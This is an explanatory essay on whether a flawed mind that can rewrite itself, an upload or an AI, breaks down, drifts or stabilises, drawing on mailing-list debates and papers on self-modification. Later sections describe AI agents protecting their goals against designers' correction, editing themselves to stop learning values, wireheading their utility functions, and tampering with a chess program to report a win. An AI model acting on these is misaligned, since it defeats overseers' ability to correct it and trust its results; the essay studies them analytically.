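# Whether a flawed mind that can rewrite itself destroys itself or becomes stable

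## The question, the possible outcomes and the feedback behind them

Self-modification is a change that a mind or agent deliberately makes to its own beliefs, emotions, goals, reasoning or code. People already do a little of it through therapy, drugs and practice. The literature, which comes from transhumanist mailing lists as well as computer science, is mostly about agents that can rewrite any part of themselves. Writers disagree about what happens when such an agent starts out flawed. Some expect it to go mad or destroy itself. Others expect it to repair itself and keep improving, and a third argument is that a paranoid mind may stay paranoid.

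Suppose that a mildly paranoid man becomes software. Before, he took unanswered messages as snubs and suspected his colleagues of talking about him, but he held down a job and kept a few friends. Now he can edit his own mind, including how readily he trusts people. He has just noticed that he runs on somebody else's computer, where staff could pause or delete him, so he makes himself less trusting, although an outside observer would want him to become a little more trusting. Then he finds that he has a habit of second-guessing his suspicions, takes it for gullibility and removes it.

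The man is an upload, also called a whole brain emulation, which is a hypothetical human mind running as software copied from a brain. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that people might learn to model small units of the brain, and so move themselves into computers, before anyone knew how to build human-level artificial intelligence. A faithful copy would have the original's faults, but software is far easier to alter than tissue. The Alignment Forum essay *3. Uploading* adds that uploads could keep backups, run faster than brains and probably merge copies of themselves that had spent days or months apart.

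He is also a reflective agent, meaning an agent that has a model of itself and can judge and change what it finds there. An AI system could be one too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) gives a formal model of self-modification in which each action has two parts. One part acts on the outside world, and the other sets either the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses) or its utility function (the measure of what it wants) for the next step. In this model, an agent that leaves itself alone keeps choosing the policy it already has. The agent doesn't need direct access to its own code. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) also counts indirect means, such as influencing an operator or exploiting a bug, so the man could modify himself by talking a technician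 into it.

Most self-modification raises no special puzzle. Someone with a bad memory but sound judgement can decide sensibly what to do about the memory. The paranoid man is in a worse position, because the judgement he uses to choose an edit may be what needs editing. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) sorts edits by whether they change the learning algorithm, the representations, the architecture, the computing substrate, or metacognition, which is roughly an agent's supervision of its own thinking. When the man deletes his second thoughts, he is editing his metacognition, and he has to check every later edit with what remains of it.

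His future self cannot help him either. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, part of a mailing-list argument with den Otter, Yudkowsky (2000) discussed whether an AI might rebuild itself around pleasure. He pointed out that a mind moves to a new design because its present design favours the move. The new design might approve, but it does not exist yet and so cannot influence the decision. The same problem occurs in ordinary engineering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns about software agents that write new skills for themselves and then grade them. If the grading is faulty, an agent can store a skill that passes its tests but fails in use, and that skill then influences the ones it writes afterwards.

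### Four ways it could end

Breakdown is the outcome in which edits leave the mind unable to function or lead it to destroy itself. Evolved brains may be fragile enough to make this likely, and the speed of change could also matter. Drawing on how years of introspection had changed his own personality, Yudkowsky thought that a mind changing gradually would build new structure to replace the old. If several things changed at once, he saw "a serious risk of insanity". This is a hunch about uploads, based on one unusual person who could not edit his own neurons.

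In drift, the mind keeps working while its goals or character move far from where they began. *Technology Will Destroy Human Nature* describes someone who has a bad day and edits his brain to feel slightly better all the time. After that change, permanent bliss repels him less than it used to, so he edits a little more. He may end up perfectly satisfied and do nothing beyond what survival requires.

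A stable flaw survives every edit because the mind does not see it as a flaw. The paranoid man might improve his memory, learn new languages and extend his life while remaining certain that his colleagues were talking about him. In stable growth, the mind becomes more capable while its flaws shrink or stay harmless.

A self-editing mind could "stabilise" with a lasting flaw or into steady growth, so a prediction that it will stabilise leaves out most of what we would want to know. A man who has become permanently suspicious, for example, has stabilised. People who argue that self-editing will not end in madness often conclude only that the mind will stabilise, and leave open what its character will be.

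A mind's starting point might stop mattering as it becomes more intelligent, in which case the paranoia would be temporary. A contributor to another thread, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, proposed doing nothing irrevocable before becoming intelligent enough to have "arrived at the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". If minds did converge in this way, the choice of first upload would be much less important. But the contributor allowed that very advanced minds might be sensitive to initial conditions, and worried more about a newly enhanced human running amok long before any convergence. Convergence on the truth would also correct the man's beliefs more than his goals, unless goals too can be true or false.

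### Four kinds of flaw

"Flawed" covers several conditions that may behave differently. A mind can hold false beliefs, as when the man thinks his colleagues are plotting. It can have bad goals. He might see the world accurately but want to ruin his colleagues. It can choose poorly, through impulsiveness or error, and so fail to act on accurate beliefs and good goals. Or its emotions can be disordered, so that it feels fear without a cause or stays afraid after the cause has gone.

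Tětek and colleagues divide the flaws of artificial agents in a similar way. Their agents may fail to pick the best action, have an inaccurate picture of what humans value, have an inaccurate picture of the environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. These flaws match human ones closely but imperfectly. An agent that discounts the future too steeply acts consistently on that preference, so it is more like a mind with a bad goal than a person who sends an angry message and regrets it in the morning. The scheme also leaves out emotion, which in people tends to do harm by impairing other faculties. Fear makes weak evidence look convincing, and anger shortens the time spent choosing.

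A mind can also endorse or disown its flaws. An endorsed flaw is one that the mind regards as correct or as part of itself, and so does not want to remove. A disowned flaw is one that it would gladly be rid of. Suppose the paranoid man is also terrified of flying and knows that the terror is silly. He would delete the terror soon after becoming software. He would keep his suspicion of his colleagues, because it seems to him to be something he has learned about them.

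A mind can fail to notice some of its own flaws. Yudkowsky's example is anosognosia, in which a patient does not know that his left arm or leg is paralysed. The condition can follow damage to the right side of the brain. The patient explains away his failure to move the limb and may become angry with anyone who tells him the truth. He will not ask for a repair, so the practical result resembles endorsement, even though he has never weighed his condition and approved of it. Yudkowsky raised the case to ask den Otter whether he really trusted himself to survive uploading and upgrading.

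Whether the mind endorses a flaw matters more as the edits accumulate. A mind that can rewrite itself will remove the flaws it dislikes early on, if it has the skill. The remaining flaws will then mostly be ones it approves of or cannot see, and it could take its long record of successful repairs as proof of its good judgement.

### A simple model of the feedback

A line of arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to follow. It is an illustration and not a finding about any real mind. Let e(n) be the size of a flaw after n edits, on a scale where 0 means no flaw and 1 means a flaw that governs every judgement. Then

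e(n+1) = g·e(n) + d

Here g is the amplification factor, the size of a flaw after one edit divided by its size before, not counting any new error. The flaw grows if g is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The term d is the new error that each edit adds, even when the editor is careful. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* notes one source of this error. An agent that picks its own changes on limited evidence can overfit, which means it selects changes that suit that evidence but serve it badly elsewhere.

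Start with a small flaw, e = 0.01, and make fifty edits.

| g | d | Flaw after 50 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | about 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 0 | about 0.00005 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | about 2.34 |

With no new error, after fifty edits the flaw has taken over the mind if g = 1.1 and almost vanished if g = 0.9. (Flaw sizes above 1 are off the scale and mean only that the flaw reached the maximum before the fiftieth edit.) No single edit would look dramatic, since even at g = 1.1 the flaw takes a little over seven edits to double.

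When g is below 1 and d is not zero, the flaw settles at d/(1 − g). For g = 0.9 and d = 0.001 this is 0.01, the same flaw the example began with, so the mind's edits would never make it more or less sane. When g is above 1, starting out sane gives little protection. With g = 1.1 and d = 0.001, a mind that starts with no flaw reaches a flaw of about 1.16 after fifty edits, nearly the same as the mind that began with a flaw and made no new mistakes.

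*Research Agenda: Supervising AIs Improving AIs* describes a thought experiment in which g could be above 1. A language model with a slight bias against some demographic group helps to prepare its successor's training data by removing text that it judges implausible. It tends to remove favourable text about the group and keep hostile text, so the successor is more biased and filters more harshly. In comparable experiments, summarised in *Iterative Finetuning Is Mostly Idempotent*, researchers gave models a trait and then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. The trait usually faded or stayed level, and only rarely grew. However, those models did not choose their own edits, so the experiments tested copying more than judgement.

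The equation uses one number for the flaw, so it cannot distinguish breakdown from drift. It also holds g fixed, although the edits may change the habits that g depends on. Yudkowsky reported that the more he practised altering himself, the less anxious he became about altering other things, and he suspected that the feelings behind a demand for proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" might be among the first to dissolve. A mind could start with g at 0.9 because it is nervous and checks everything, then remove the nervousness because it sees it as a flaw, and end up with g at 1.1. g could also fall if an early edit made the mind better at spotting mistakes.

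Flaws also interact. Suppose the man's false beliefs and his fear would each shrink by a tenth per edit on its own, but each also adds a fifth of its own size to the other. If the two flaws are equal in size, both grow by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per edit, even though someone who studied either one alone would have judged it harmless.

### What decides between the outcomes

We need to settle which flaws grow. A false belief, a cruel goal and a habit of careless choice are unlikely to all have the same amplification factor, and Tětek and colleagues find that they don't in their model.

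Another question is whether the mind can check its edits before it has to live with them. Den Otter (1999), *Re: IA vs. AI*, suggested that an upload run copies of himself at very slow speed, try out different settings on them, and then either terminate each copy or merge with it. If the tests went well, the upload would upgrade and begin again from the new state. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the copies would mind being killed. Another difficulty is that the flawed mind has to judge the results itself. Rollback, or returning to a saved earlier version after a bad edit, is only useful to a mind that can tell the edit was bad, and the paranoid man may see a more suspicious copy of himself as an improvement.

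It is also unclear whether consent makes drift acceptable. The man who edited himself into permanent bliss agreed to every step, and nobody deceived or forced him. If his agreement is enough, then drift is just growing up in an unexpected direction. If it isn't, somebody has to decide whether to go by the judgement of the man who made the first edit, who would have refused the outcome, or the man he became, who has no complaints.

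## The case that self-editing ends in breakdown

The paranoid man edits himself badly because his judgement is bad. But an upload who began sane, careful and well-intentioned could also go mad, if evolved brains cannot tolerate much rewriting. In the mailing-list argument of March 2000, Yudkowsky compared people who upgrade themselves with a seed AI, a program designed to improve itself. "The seed AI is designed to tolerate change," he wrote. "We are not."

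### How a sensible edit could do harm

Each part of a brain evolved alongside the others. A region that registers threats works well only if the signals that drive and restrain it are of roughly the usual strength. Improving one part therefore exposes the parts connected to it to conditions they did not evolve for, which may make the whole brain work worse.

Williams syndrome suggests how self-editing could go wrong. A missing stretch of chromosome 7 causes the condition, and children who have it are extremely sociable and lack the ordinary fear of strangers. They often talk early and in complex sentences, yet may never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon pointed to scans and post-mortem studies that found a shrunken cortex at the back of the brain and frontal lobes of about normal size. On his account, the frontal lobes dominate because the back of the cortex is weak,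 so an interest in people and words crowds out much else. An upload who knew that the frontal cortex grew a great deal during human evolution might enlarge his own, and could end up with the same imbalance.

A rival to Deacon's explanation is that children who find shapes and numbers hard may simply get more practice at talking to people, as someone without arms becomes dexterous with his feet. But practice wouldn't explain their missing fear. The verbal gift is also smaller than it appears, since people with the syndrome make characteristic errors of grammar and learn new languages no faster than anyone else. The case supports the idea that the proportions between brain regions matter, but we can't learn from it how far a healthy adult could shift them before something went wrong.

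Billions of people have relied on the human brain over thousands of generations, but that record shows only that it is sturdy under the conditions those people met. Brains keep working when they lose single neurons, because any brain that couldn't would have failed long ago. None of our ancestors had twice the usual frontal cortex, so natural selection had no chance to weed out brains that would have coped badly with it. A simple mechanism sometimes happens to work far outside the range in which it evolved, but an uploaded mind would have to try such a change to find out whether its own brain could handle it.

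Psychosis suggests that the safe range is narrow in at least some directions. An ordinary student can quickly become convinced that everyone around him belongs to a conspiracy. Drugs, brain tumours and lack of sleep can all cause this. The leading explanations involve too much dopamine in one place or too little glutamate in another, and the imbalance is slight enough that researchers have had trouble finding it. An upload who turned up his dopamine signalling to make himself more motivated could become psychotic without trying anything that looked drastic.

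Still, most people who miss a night's sleep or take a stimulant do not become psychotic, so a mind can tolerate some disturbance, at least of the common kinds. An upload could change thousands of things that nobody has ever varied in a living person, and for most of these we don't know how much change a mind can tolerate.

### Running out of tolerance

A person might safely make one edit, or even several, but the more worrying claim is that each success makes the next edit more dangerous. After an upload enlarges his frontal cortex, his brain is already compensating for that change. If he then alters his memory, his brain has less capacity to adjust, and by the sixth edit it may have none left.

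Suppose that each edit either works or permanently ruins the mind. The chance of surviving a series of edits is then the product of the chances of surviving each one. If the risk stays at 1%, the chance of surviving 20 edits is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the risk rises by one percentage point with each edit, from 1% to 20%, the chance is 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.80, or about 10%.

The risk could also fall, because a mind that makes itself more intelligent may get better at editing itself. In the last column of the table, the first edit is five times as risky as in the other two columns, but each successful edit halves the risk of the next one.

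| Edits made | Risk stays at 1% | Risk rises by one point per edit | Risk starts at 5% and halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 10% | 90% |

*Chance that the mind is still intact. The risks are invented for illustration.*

After five edits the three minds have done about equally well, so an upload could not tell from his own record which column he was in. For the mind with the rising risk, the chance of having survived every edit stays above 50% through the eleventh and falls below 50% with the twelfth. It would therefore be a serious mistake to take ten successes as proof of skill.

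So the pessimist has to show that fragility grows faster than skill, and that different edits use up the same limited tolerance. A shared tolerance is plausible for changes to mood, sleep and attention, because these affect one another constantly. It is much less plausible for an upload who sharpens his colour vision one year and his memory for names the next. Some edits might restore tolerance by undoing earlier damage. The multiplication is sound, but nobody has measured the risks that go into it.

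Backups would limit the harm from some ruinous edits to a few lost days, provided somebody noticed the damage. But some kinds of madness may develop slowly. An upload could test an edit on a copy of himself for a week, find the copy cheerful and productive, adopt the change, and go mad in the third month. By then he might have made a dozen further edits that depended on the first.

Gradual changes in what a person wants would be harder still to catch. Things matter to us largely because of our emotions, so someone who adjusts his emotional balance may slightly change his goals without meaning to. If each shift is small, no single one would alarm him. This drift can also lead to breakdown, because a man who gradually stops caring whether he stays sane will take bigger risks with the next edit.

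### Algernon's Law

An early version of the argument appeared in *Algernon's Law*, a guide to improving the brain by surgery, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. In it, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". He reasoned that if a simple mutation could make people far cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have already occurred and spread. Since we don't have it, either no simple mutation has that effect or any that does has drawbacks.

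He expected that enhancing one ability would weaken others. His main proposal was to stimulate one mental faculty continuously, ideally from childhood, so that it took over neurons from neighbouring faculties. Those faculties would lose resources or begin to work more like it. Any abilities that the stimulated faculty used heavily might then grow too, weakening the abilities that competed with them. He thought there was "basically no way" to predict these side effects.

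Yudkowsky also considered removing unpleasant emotions, which many uploads would probably want to do early on. He thought boredom and burnout could go without much harm, but he worried more about frustration. He borrowed the example of the Sphex wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow and inspects the burrow before pulling the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. A person would get frustrated and try something else, but someone who had deleted his frustration because it felt bad might lose the ability to notice that he was stuck.

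That example is troubling because frustration is a clear case of a disowned flaw. Someone who deleted it would feel better at once and believe he had made an easy repair, when he had damaged his own reasoning. The proposed solution, which requires far more knowledge than deletion, was to trace the wiring, keep the signal that prompts a new approach, and block the one that drains energy.

A cruder way to get more energy is to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. This is a form of wireheading, or changing one's own pleasure or reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track. Yudkowsky described rats that pressed a lever for this stimulation until they starved, ignoring the food beside them. Other rats had a wire in a centre that produces the contentment of a full stomach. They pressed the lever, leaned back for ten seconds and pressed again, and did not starve.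 He suggested giving people weak, constant stimulation of the first kind to keep them working. The rats that starved are the clearest example here of a creature destroying itself by controlling its own brain, though they could not foresee the result as a person might.

Yudkowsky was still writing as an enthusiast. He said that people could get around the law, though only deliberately, and that they could design sets of changes that would each do harm alone but help together. He also assumed that the brain's newer mechanisms did not depend much on one another, since otherwise evolution would have had trouble improving them further. That fits poorly with the claim that every part relies on all the others. If the parts are tightly interlocked, a good change may have failed to evolve only because it needed ten mutations at once, and its absence would then be weak evidence that it has a hidden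 drawback.

### The warning to den Otter

By March 2000 Yudkowsky had become much less confident that people could edit their own minds. He said that working out how to write an AI's goal system had taught him what happens when an evolved mind begins to see its own workings in detail. He told den Otter that if he went through the same process, his personality would look as though it had been through a shredder. He also warned of the risk of insanity from several fast changes at once, and of "an unknown circular-logic effect embedding itself".

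He didn't say what that effect would be. One possibility is that an upload would treat every doubt about editing as a symptom of anxiety, and so as another reason to edit the anxiety away. The upload could be articulate and calm throughout.

Yudkowsky thought that a slow transition in the right order would probably produce somebody like himself, at least up to the point he had reached, but he could not predict what came after. An upload would probably gain control of his emotions before he raised his intelligence, and could then choose how he reacted emotionally to becoming smarter. Yudkowsky's own experience was no guide to this. He also wrote that a person would be as dead as if he had been shot if none of his thoughts, emotions or original motives survived the upgrade.

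Den Otter answered that an AI could also make a very bad decision while upgrading itself. Yudkowsky agreed but said that he and den Otter could too, and that he would trust the AI over either of them. He suspected that people who preferred to trust themselves had a bias that had helped their ancestors in tribal politics, and that they hadn't read enough about brain damage.

The exemption for AI depends on the sort of AI. Engineers could in principle build a mind from separate modules, understand what each one does, and have the mind prove that an upgrade is correct before installing it. Such a mind wouldn't have a stock of evolved tolerance to use up. It might also help people by changing one thing in a brain while adjusting the five things that depend on it. Yudkowsky suggested to den Otter that the most rational plan might be to build the AI first and let it do the upgrading. But a correct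 module can still make the whole mind worse in a world its designers did not foresee. And training produces today's large language models without engineers deciding what each part should do, so it isn't clear that the exemption covers them.

### When a person can improve on evolution

An upload could keep his brain's proportions intact by speeding up every part by the same factor, or by adding neurons everywhere in the same ratio. Evolution couldn't try these changes at scale because cells can only fire so fast and a skull can only hold so many of them, so the absence of such changes isn't a sign that they do harm. If this is right, an upload could become much more capable without upsetting the balance between his frontal lobes and the rest of his brain.

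Running faster has its own difficulties, however. Brains have no central clock, and they learn to connect events partly by how close together in time the events occur. An upload who ran a thousand times faster than his colleagues would wait almost six weeks, in his own time, for a reply that took them an hour. That could be disastrous for a man who already reads unanswered messages as snubs. He could avoid the problem by spending his time among people running at the same speed. Adding neurons evenly is not simple either, because someone still has to decide how to connect them.

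Biologists have also objected to the picture of the brain as a delicate balance of chemicals. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano has called robustness a fundamental characteristic of biological systems, and people sometimes learn to compensate for severe brain damage. A brain that received small enhancements several years apart might adapt to each one before the next. Its tolerance may therefore recover between edits, which weakens the claim that tolerance only decreases.

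But robustness can also get in the way of improvement, since a system that resists accidental disturbance will tend to resist deliberate changes too. If someone raises the level of a brain chemical, for example, the brain may become less sensitive to it. An upload could prevent that response by holding its sensitivity constant, but this would switch off one of the mechanisms that made his brain robust. Editing slowly would let those mechanisms work, but it would give up the speed that makes being software attractive.

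In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offered a way to tell promising changes from reckless ones. They accepted that it is hard to improve a complex system we barely understand, and noted that even ordinary medicine, which only tries to repair things, often fails. They proposed that before making a change, we should ask why we have not already evolved to be that way, and they thought there were three kinds of good answer.

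Circumstances may have changed since the brain evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and around 60% in newborn babies. A brain that used more energy was a liability when food was scarce, and a bigger one made birth more dangerous. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced both problems. An upload doesn't eat and isn't born, so this answer is stronger for him, but it explains only why brains aren't larger or more active and doesn't justify rearranging them.

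We may also want something that natural selection did not favour. Anxiety, jealousy and quick dissatisfaction may have helped our ancestors to leave descendants while making them miserable. Bostrom and Sandberg imagined a drug that makes people more compassionate. Greater compassion might have harmed an ancestor who spared his enemies and then had to fight them again, but it could benefit everyone around him. When we use this answer, we should be able to name the disadvantage that kept the trait rare and say why we would accept it. If we can't think of one, we may have missed a serious side effect.

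The last kind of answer is that evolution could not reach the improvement. The appendix causes dangerous infections and we can live without it. But a small appendix is more likely to become inflamed than a large one, so people with a slightly smaller appendix would have done worse, and the appendix never disappeared. A surgeon can remove it in one operation. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, pointing out that an engineer can start from a goal, work backwards and make all the changes at once. They added that expecting to beat evolution will become more reasonable as technology advances.

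Yudkowsky warned den Otter against making the full set of changes at once. His warning conflicts less than it seems to with the advice to make them together, because an engineer who knows which changes compensate for one another is in a different position from a man whose personality is shifting in several ways he doesn't understand. But going slowly is not always safer, since some combinations of changes would be harmless if installed together and ruinous if installed one at a time.

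All three answers depend on knowing what a trait is for. Bostrom and Sandberg gave sleep as an example where we don't. Stimulants let people stay awake longer, and if sleep only saved energy, a well-fed person could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so they recommended caution. An upload might delete his need for sleep in his first week because he has no body to rest, but lack of sleep is a known cause of psychosis. Bostrom and Sandberg would allow a change without a full explanation if long use or animal studies had shown it to be safe, but the first uploads would have no such evidence.

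Their method doesn't refute the argument from used-up tolerance, because it assesses one change at a time, and twenty changes in a row could pass while the person became steadily more fragile. It also relies on the judgment of whoever applies it. If the paranoid man were asked why people evolved to be suspicious, he would say that other people are dangerous, and he would feel justified in keeping his suspicion.

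### Whether a person is a safer starting point than a designed AI

The first mind to rewrite itself thoroughly might be an upload or an AI that engineers designed. Either could end badly, and people who fear one often recommend the other.

Supporters of uploading start from the fact that many reasonably sane people already exist. Nobody knows how to write human values into a program, but a faithful copy of a kind person would have them from the start. An emulation accurate enough to work at all would also probably have roughly the motives of the original, while a company building an AI can neglect safety and still get something that works. If a thousand people uploaded together and a few were dangerous, the rest could stop them. And brains are so tangled that an upload might take a long time to make himself much more intelligent, which would give others time to intervene.

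Each of these points has an answer. A slightly wrong model of how neurons work might produce an uploaded copy of a person that talks like the original but has lost some of his feeling for other people. Ordinary people have often behaved badly when they gained power over others, and evolution may have made them good at gaining it. Even a faithful copy, who would care about the same things as the original when he first woke, might have edited himself a hundred times about two years later. The tangled structure of his brain slows this editing, but it also makes each edit dangerous. Some people also fear a mad upload more than a faulty AI. An indifferent AI might kill everybody without wanting anyone to suffer, while an upload would still have human feelings about other people and could want to hurt them.

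In the exchange with den Otter, Yudkowsky gave at least a 30% chance of success to a "Sysop Mind", an AI that would run the world's computing much as an operating system runs a machine and protect everyone inside it. He gave any particular person at most a 0.1% chance of uploading successfully without one, even if the technology existed. He preferred the Sysop even though, by his account, he and den Otter agreed that an AI's motives were a coin flip, and that it might turn out friendly or might wipe everybody out.

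The argument that followed shows that the 0.1% was mostly about conflict between uploads, not how often they go mad. Yudkowsky expected the first upload to pull ahead to gain power over all the others, and if a thousand people try and only one survives, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Den Otter replied that intelligent uploads would see the bad odds and make a deal, backed by the threat of retaliation. He thought 10% to 70% was more realistic, the same range Yudkowsky was by then giving for the AI. Neither man had any data. If den Otter was right about the deal, the 0.1% is very weak evidence about breakdown.

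Hanson argued in 1994 that cheap copying could make Darwinian selection a powerful influence on human values again. Uploads who valued life even when it was hard or short would reproduce quickly, and wages would fall although total wealth rose. The same pressure could favor uploads who are willing to edit themselves, even if uploads never fight each other. A cautious upload could avoid most of the dangers described here by leaving his mind alone, but he would then have to compete for work with copies who had taken the risk and so far survived.

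## The case that self-editing leads to stable growth

People who expect self-editing to go well usually rely on one of two arguments, which they often conflate. The preservation argument is that a mind judges each proposed edit by the goals it already has, so a kind upload would refuse an edit that made him cruel. The repair argument is that a mind which wants to be accurate and good will treat its own defects as mistakes and fix them, so a bad-tempered upload would gradually become easier to live with. A flawed mind could improve only through repair, since preservation just maintains the goals it already has. The two can also conflict, because a mind that protects its goals from corruption will also protect them from improvement.

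### Why an agent would protect its goals

Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to avoid changing its goals, because a changed successor would not pursue the original goals. Suppose an agent loves books, and somebody offers to edit it so that it wants to burn them. The edited agent would be glad to burn books, but the agent deciding still loves them, so it refuses. A peaceful man would likewise refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, even if he were certain to be happier after taking it. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions in this way.

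The book-lover comes from a talk Omohundro gave the same year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He pointed out that the effects of an edit last unusually long. A faster algorithm helps an agent for the rest of its existence, and a slight change to its goals does harm, by its present standards, for just as long. He therefore expected such agents to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also expected them to spell out their goals so that later versions, which would make edits too, would know what the edits were for.

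Omohundro did not expect this caution to stop agents from editing themselves. If engineers made an AI averse to changing its own code, he thought, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software and edit that instead. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the underlying assumption that an AI able to improve itself will do so because greater capability helps with almost any goal. He describes this assumption as standard in accounts of AI catastrophe. An agent that wants to preserve its goals may do better to leave itself alone if it can't tell whether an edit would change them.

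Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objected to calling such behaviour a drive and preferred to describe it as an action an agent takes to get something else. On that description, we should expect an agent to give up its goals whenever it benefits from doing so, and Omohundro allowed three exceptions of roughly this kind. An agent's goal might refer to its own goal system, so that it could succeed only by rewriting its stored goals. An agent might delete part of a very long utility function to save memory, if it never expected to need that part. Or it might change its goals to influence somebody else. For example, an agent facing a blackmailer could openly edit itself to hate giving in more than anything else, so that the blackmailer would have nothing to gain.

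A bad agent might even improve by changing its goals to influence others. Suppose an AI wants to turn everything, including people, into paperclips, but inspectors will shut it down unless it really comes to care about human life. If it can't fool them, changing its goals may be its best chance of making any paperclips. By the time it is powerful enough to ignore the inspectors, it no longer wants to harm anybody. But this improvement depends on inspectors who can see what the AI wants, and an upload working alone on his own mind has no such inspectors.

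### Three ways to judge an edit

Goal preservation can protect an agent only if the agent predicts and evaluates its future correctly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* makes this condition precise by comparing three kinds of agent.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. A prisoner who reasoned this way would edit himself to love his cell, because he would then rate his life there highly. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts its own behaviour as though it had not been edited. A man who reasoned this way might delete his fear of heights and then plan his week as if he would still be careful on ladders. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts what its edited self would do.

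The difference matters for an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each turn. It finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its ordinary play earns, say, 0.6 a turn. After the edit, every move would score the same, so it would have no reason to choose good ones, and its play would earn only 0.1 a turn by the original standard. The edit takes effect on the next turn, and each turn counts nine-tenths as much as the one before.

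| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of making the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

*The rewards are invented for illustration.*

With this discounting, a steady reward of 1 has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so ordinary play, at 0.6 a turn, is worth 6. The hedonistic agent expects perfect scores for ever after the edit, so it values the edit at 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well, so it sees no difference between editing and not editing. The realistic agent values the edit at 1.5, which is 0.6 for the present turn plus 0.9 for all the careless turns after it.

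According to the theorem about hedonistic agents, no plan can beat setting the utility function to its maximum. In the worst case, an agent that did this would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and people might find it hard to stop the agent. The theorem holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the edit, because it still judges that behaviour by the edited utility function.

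The ignorant agent gives the same value to any two plans that differ only in how it edits itself, so it has no reason either to ruin itself or to avoid doing so. A Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock counts as having modified itself, and an ignorant rover would have expected to drive just as well afterwards.

The realistic agent is safe, given certain assumptions. If it begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and it considers a replacement that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so adopting the replacement would lower its expected utility, and an agent following an optimal policy wouldn't do that. Any replacement it adopts must therefore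 be optimal too, and the same reasoning covers the next edit. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. A successor might also contain bad instructions for situations that the agent's own choices never lead to.

Hibbard had already proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, assuming that the agent edits only when it strictly gains by it. The later theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, including those that settle ties arbitrarily. But Hibbard's assumption would also be a useful rule for an ignorant agent. Such an agent never sees any gain in an edit, so the rule would protect it from its own poor foresight. An upload who is bad at predicting his own behavior could adopt the same rule. It would stop him from editing himself out of boredom, but not from making edits that he wrongly expects to benefit from.

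The realistic agent knows exactly what each edit will do to it, which no real agent does. For example, an AI that wants to make money might edit itself to enjoy work for its own sake, so that it works harder, and end up working constantly for no pay. A realistic agent would have foreseen this and refused the edit. The theorem also assumes perfect choices at the start, and small imperfections can change the result. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. The chess player will not rewrite its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win.

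### Protecting a bad goal

The theorem holds for any utility function that ignores the edits themselves. A realistic agent that wants to ruin its colleagues will keep wanting to ruin them, and it will choose its edits with that goal in mind. Goal preservation therefore makes the agent stable, but it also preserves any bad goal the agent started with.

If designers discover that they specified a goal wrongly, the agent will resist correction. It may also resist learning new values. Hibbard thought that people could not adequately describe their values in any set of rules, so an AI should learn those values statistically and adapt as humanity changes. He wanted the intention behind the design to stay constant while the learned values developed. But if learning changes the agent's utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning, because its future utility function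 might lead it away from its current goals.

Goal preservation can also protect a false belief. An agent sometimes has to try actions that look inferior under its current beliefs to discover that those beliefs are wrong. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* notes that a realistic agent may consider these experiments a waste and edit itself to stop making them. It would then lose its chance to learn that they were worthwhile. An upload who stopped checking his opinions because he was confident in them would be making the same mistake.

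People don't have the tidy goals that these theorems require. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone who drives to a shop only because he needs groceries. After a hundred trips he has grown fond of the drive, and he misses it when he moves to another city. People have also come to care about the enslavement of strangers after years of indifference, which looks more like a change in their values than a better strategy for pursuing them. An upload would therefore be more likely than a realistic agent to drift in character, but he would also have more room to become a better person.

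### How a mind might repair itself

Omohundro gave a reason to expect that even an agent that guards its goals will repair some of its flaws. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. You could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and ending up no better off by your own standards. Anyone who noticed could profit by selling you the tickets. Competition tends to remove such weaknesses, but only where a competitor is already exploiting them. An agent that can examine its own mind can look for every weakness that anyone might exploit, and it has a reason to remove those it can fix without too much effort.

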